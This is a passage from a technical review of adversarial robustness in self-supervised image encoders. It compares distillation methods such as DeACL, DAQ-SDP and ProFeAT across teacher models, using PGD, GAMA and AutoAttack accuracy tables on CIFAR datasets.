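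DAQ-SDP itself raised AutoAttack accuracy modestly, by 1.23 points for SimCLR, 1.40 for BYOL and 0.49 for SimSiam. With a ResNet-18 and a SimCLR teacher it added nothing, which Zhang, Tang and Cao attribute to the smaller network's lack of capacity. In an ablation on CIFAR-100, varied augmentation alone raised PGD accuracy from 30.68% to 32.11%, the weight attack alone to 32.37%, and the two together to 33.09%. Varied augmentation still reached 31.56% when all four kinds of input shared their batch-normalisation layers, so separate layers account for only part of its benefit.

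### Robust on the training images, less so on new ones

Zhang, Tang and Cao also measured accuracy under PGD on the training images, using students of SimCLR teachers.

| Dataset | Second stage | Training images (%) | Test images (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DeACL | 75.59 | 56.55 | 19.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | DAQ-SDP | 75.27 | 58.50 | 16.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | DeACL | 52.98 | 30.68 | 22.30 |
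| CIFAR-100 | DAQ-SDP | 50.63 | 33.08 | 17.55 |

DeACL's student resists PGD on three quarters of the CIFAR-10 training images but loses much of that resistance on new images. Supervised adversarial training has the same problem. This pattern seems to count against the complaint that attacks without negative examples are poor training material, since a student trained on attacks that were too weak or badly directed would be expected to fail on the training images too. However, PGD overstates DeACL's robustness by about nine points, and there are no AutoAttack figures for the training images, so the true training robustness is probably lower.

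### Larger networks and a harder dataset

DeACL gains less than expected from a larger network. On CIFAR-100 with WRN-34-10, a wide network with four times as many weights as ResNet-18, it scored 23.82% under AutoAttack, while TRADES with labels scored 25.72%. Addepalli and colleagues think the student copies its teacher too closely, including features that serve only the teacher's self-supervised task. Their method, ProFeAT, adds a projection head and applies part of the loss to its output, so the student's own representation can differ more from the teacher's. It also augments the student's images more strongly than the teacher's. ProFeAT scored 26.81%, slightly above TRADES.

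They also compared teachers on this network, using a trainable projection head with random initial weights. They tested with the GAMA attack, which gives results close to AutoAttack's in less time.

| Teacher | Negatives? | Teacher, clean (%) | Student, clean (%) | Student, GAMA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | No | 72.97 | 63.19 | 26.82 |
| SimSiam | No | 68.60 | 63.46 | 26.69 |
| MoCo v3 | Yes | 72.48 | 65.57 | 26.65 |
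| SimCLR | Yes | 67.98 | 62.20 | 26.13 |
| DINO | No | 68.75 | 60.61 | 24.80 |
| Barlow Twins | No | 67.74 | 60.69 | 24.48 |

Here BYOL and SimSiam are marginally ahead of both contrastive teachers, and all four are within 0.7 points of one another. DINO and Barlow Twins are about two points behind. Barlow Twins also came last in the DeACL comparison, so it may really be a weaker teacher, but BYOL and SimSiam do not share that weakness.

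Addepalli and colleagues warn that this is not a fair ranking, because they used default settings for every teacher in the table. Tuning SimCLR's settings raised its student to 26.57%, which closed most of its gap to BYOL.

The teacher's clean accuracy predicts the student's robustness well within one method but much less well between methods. Training the SimCLR teacher for 100 epochs instead of 1,000 lowered its accuracy from 70.85% to 55.73% and its student's robust accuracy from 27.41% to 20.86%. But BYOL's teacher was over four points more accurate than SimSiam's, and their students were equally robust. DINO's teacher was about as accurate as SimSiam's, yet its student was 1.89 points less robust. Something else the teacher has learned must matter, though the students' own clean accuracy accounts for roughly half of the shortfall for DINO and Barlow Twins.

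### Public encoders trained on more data

Other researchers use a frozen teacher to protect encoders that someone else has already trained. FARE, as *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes it, fine-tunes a copy of CLIP, a contrastive model of images and captions. PGD distorts the copy's output, and training pulls it back towards the frozen original's. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) also applies FARE to DINO and DINOv2, neither of which uses negative examples. *LORE* (2025) reports much higher robustness for DINOv2 than for CLIP under the same perturbations on the same dataset. This reverses the ranking that started the dispute, but CLIP also learned from captions and from different images, which could easily explain the gap.

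Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, test 11 pre-training methods and find that their robustness ranking depends on the pre-training data. With encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10, the defence kept 80.18% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with BYOL and 74.70% with SimCLR. With encoders pre-trained on ImageNet, it kept 66.69% with BYOL and 78.07% with SimCLR. The defence fine-tunes with labels and combines each encoder with two others, including one trained with SimCLR, so none of these figures measures the robustness of contrastive or non-contrastive learning alone.

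### What a fixed teacher can do in place of negatives

With a BYOL or SimSiam teacher, DeACL has no negative examples in either stage. With ResNet-34 and a BYOL teacher, it still reached 47.67% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as the 47.61% that Zhang, Tang and Cao list for DynACL with AIR, a strong contrastive method. This is unexpected because DeACL's attack only pushes the student's output away from one target, so it should lack direction, as the attack on SimSiam does.

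Targeting the attack no longer helped in two-stage training. TARO's targeted attack was associated with a gain of almost 12 points for SimSiam in joint training, but in the second stage of DeACL it lowered AutoAttack accuracy by two to three points for every teacher. It raised clean accuracy by a similar amount, so it may be acting as a milder attack, probably because moving a representation toward one chosen image is harder than moving it away from its training target by the easiest route. A larger $\lambda$ might recover the lost robustness.

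Negatives were harmful in the second stage. When the DeACL paper added a contrastive component to the student's loss, AutoAttack accuracy fell from 45.31% to 34.18% and clean accuracy fell by eight points. Negatives are largely unnecessary there because the teacher already gives different images different targets. The teacher is also frozen, so its targets don't change if the student loses information, whereas BYORL's target network gradually loses whatever the online network drops.

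With stable targets, weak attacks may also be enough for training. BYORL needed more than five PGD steps to become robust at all. When Addepalli and colleagues cut DeACL's attack from five steps to two on CIFAR-100, AutoAttack accuracy fell only from 23.92% to 23.45%. They used a SimCLR teacher, but neither the attack nor the student's loss used negatives.

DeACL's robustness can't all be credited to the teacher, because DeACL also changed other settings. With strong augmentation in the second stage, its AutoAttack accuracy was 6.93%, below the 24.41% of jointly trained SimSiam. Separately, lowering the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) from 0.0005 to the 0.000001 that RoCL and ACL use reduced DeACL's accuracy to 34.77%. Nobody has tried the better settings on jointly trained SimSiam, so they may account for some of the gain that appears to come from the teacher.

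A fixed teacher does not rule out collapse either. Suppose the best constant output has an average similarity of 0.4 to the teacher's targets. With $\lambda=2$, its loss is $-0.4-2=-2.4$. A student that matches the teacher perfectly on clean images but has a similarity of only 0.6 under attack has a higher loss, $-1-1.2=-2.2$. DeACL has not had this problem with $\lambda$ up to 5, but Addepalli and colleagues encountered it when they applied the clean term only after the projection head and the adversarial term only before it. As they raised the adversarial weight from 1 to 100, clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 67.34% to 8.23%, and robust accuracy never exceeded 8%.
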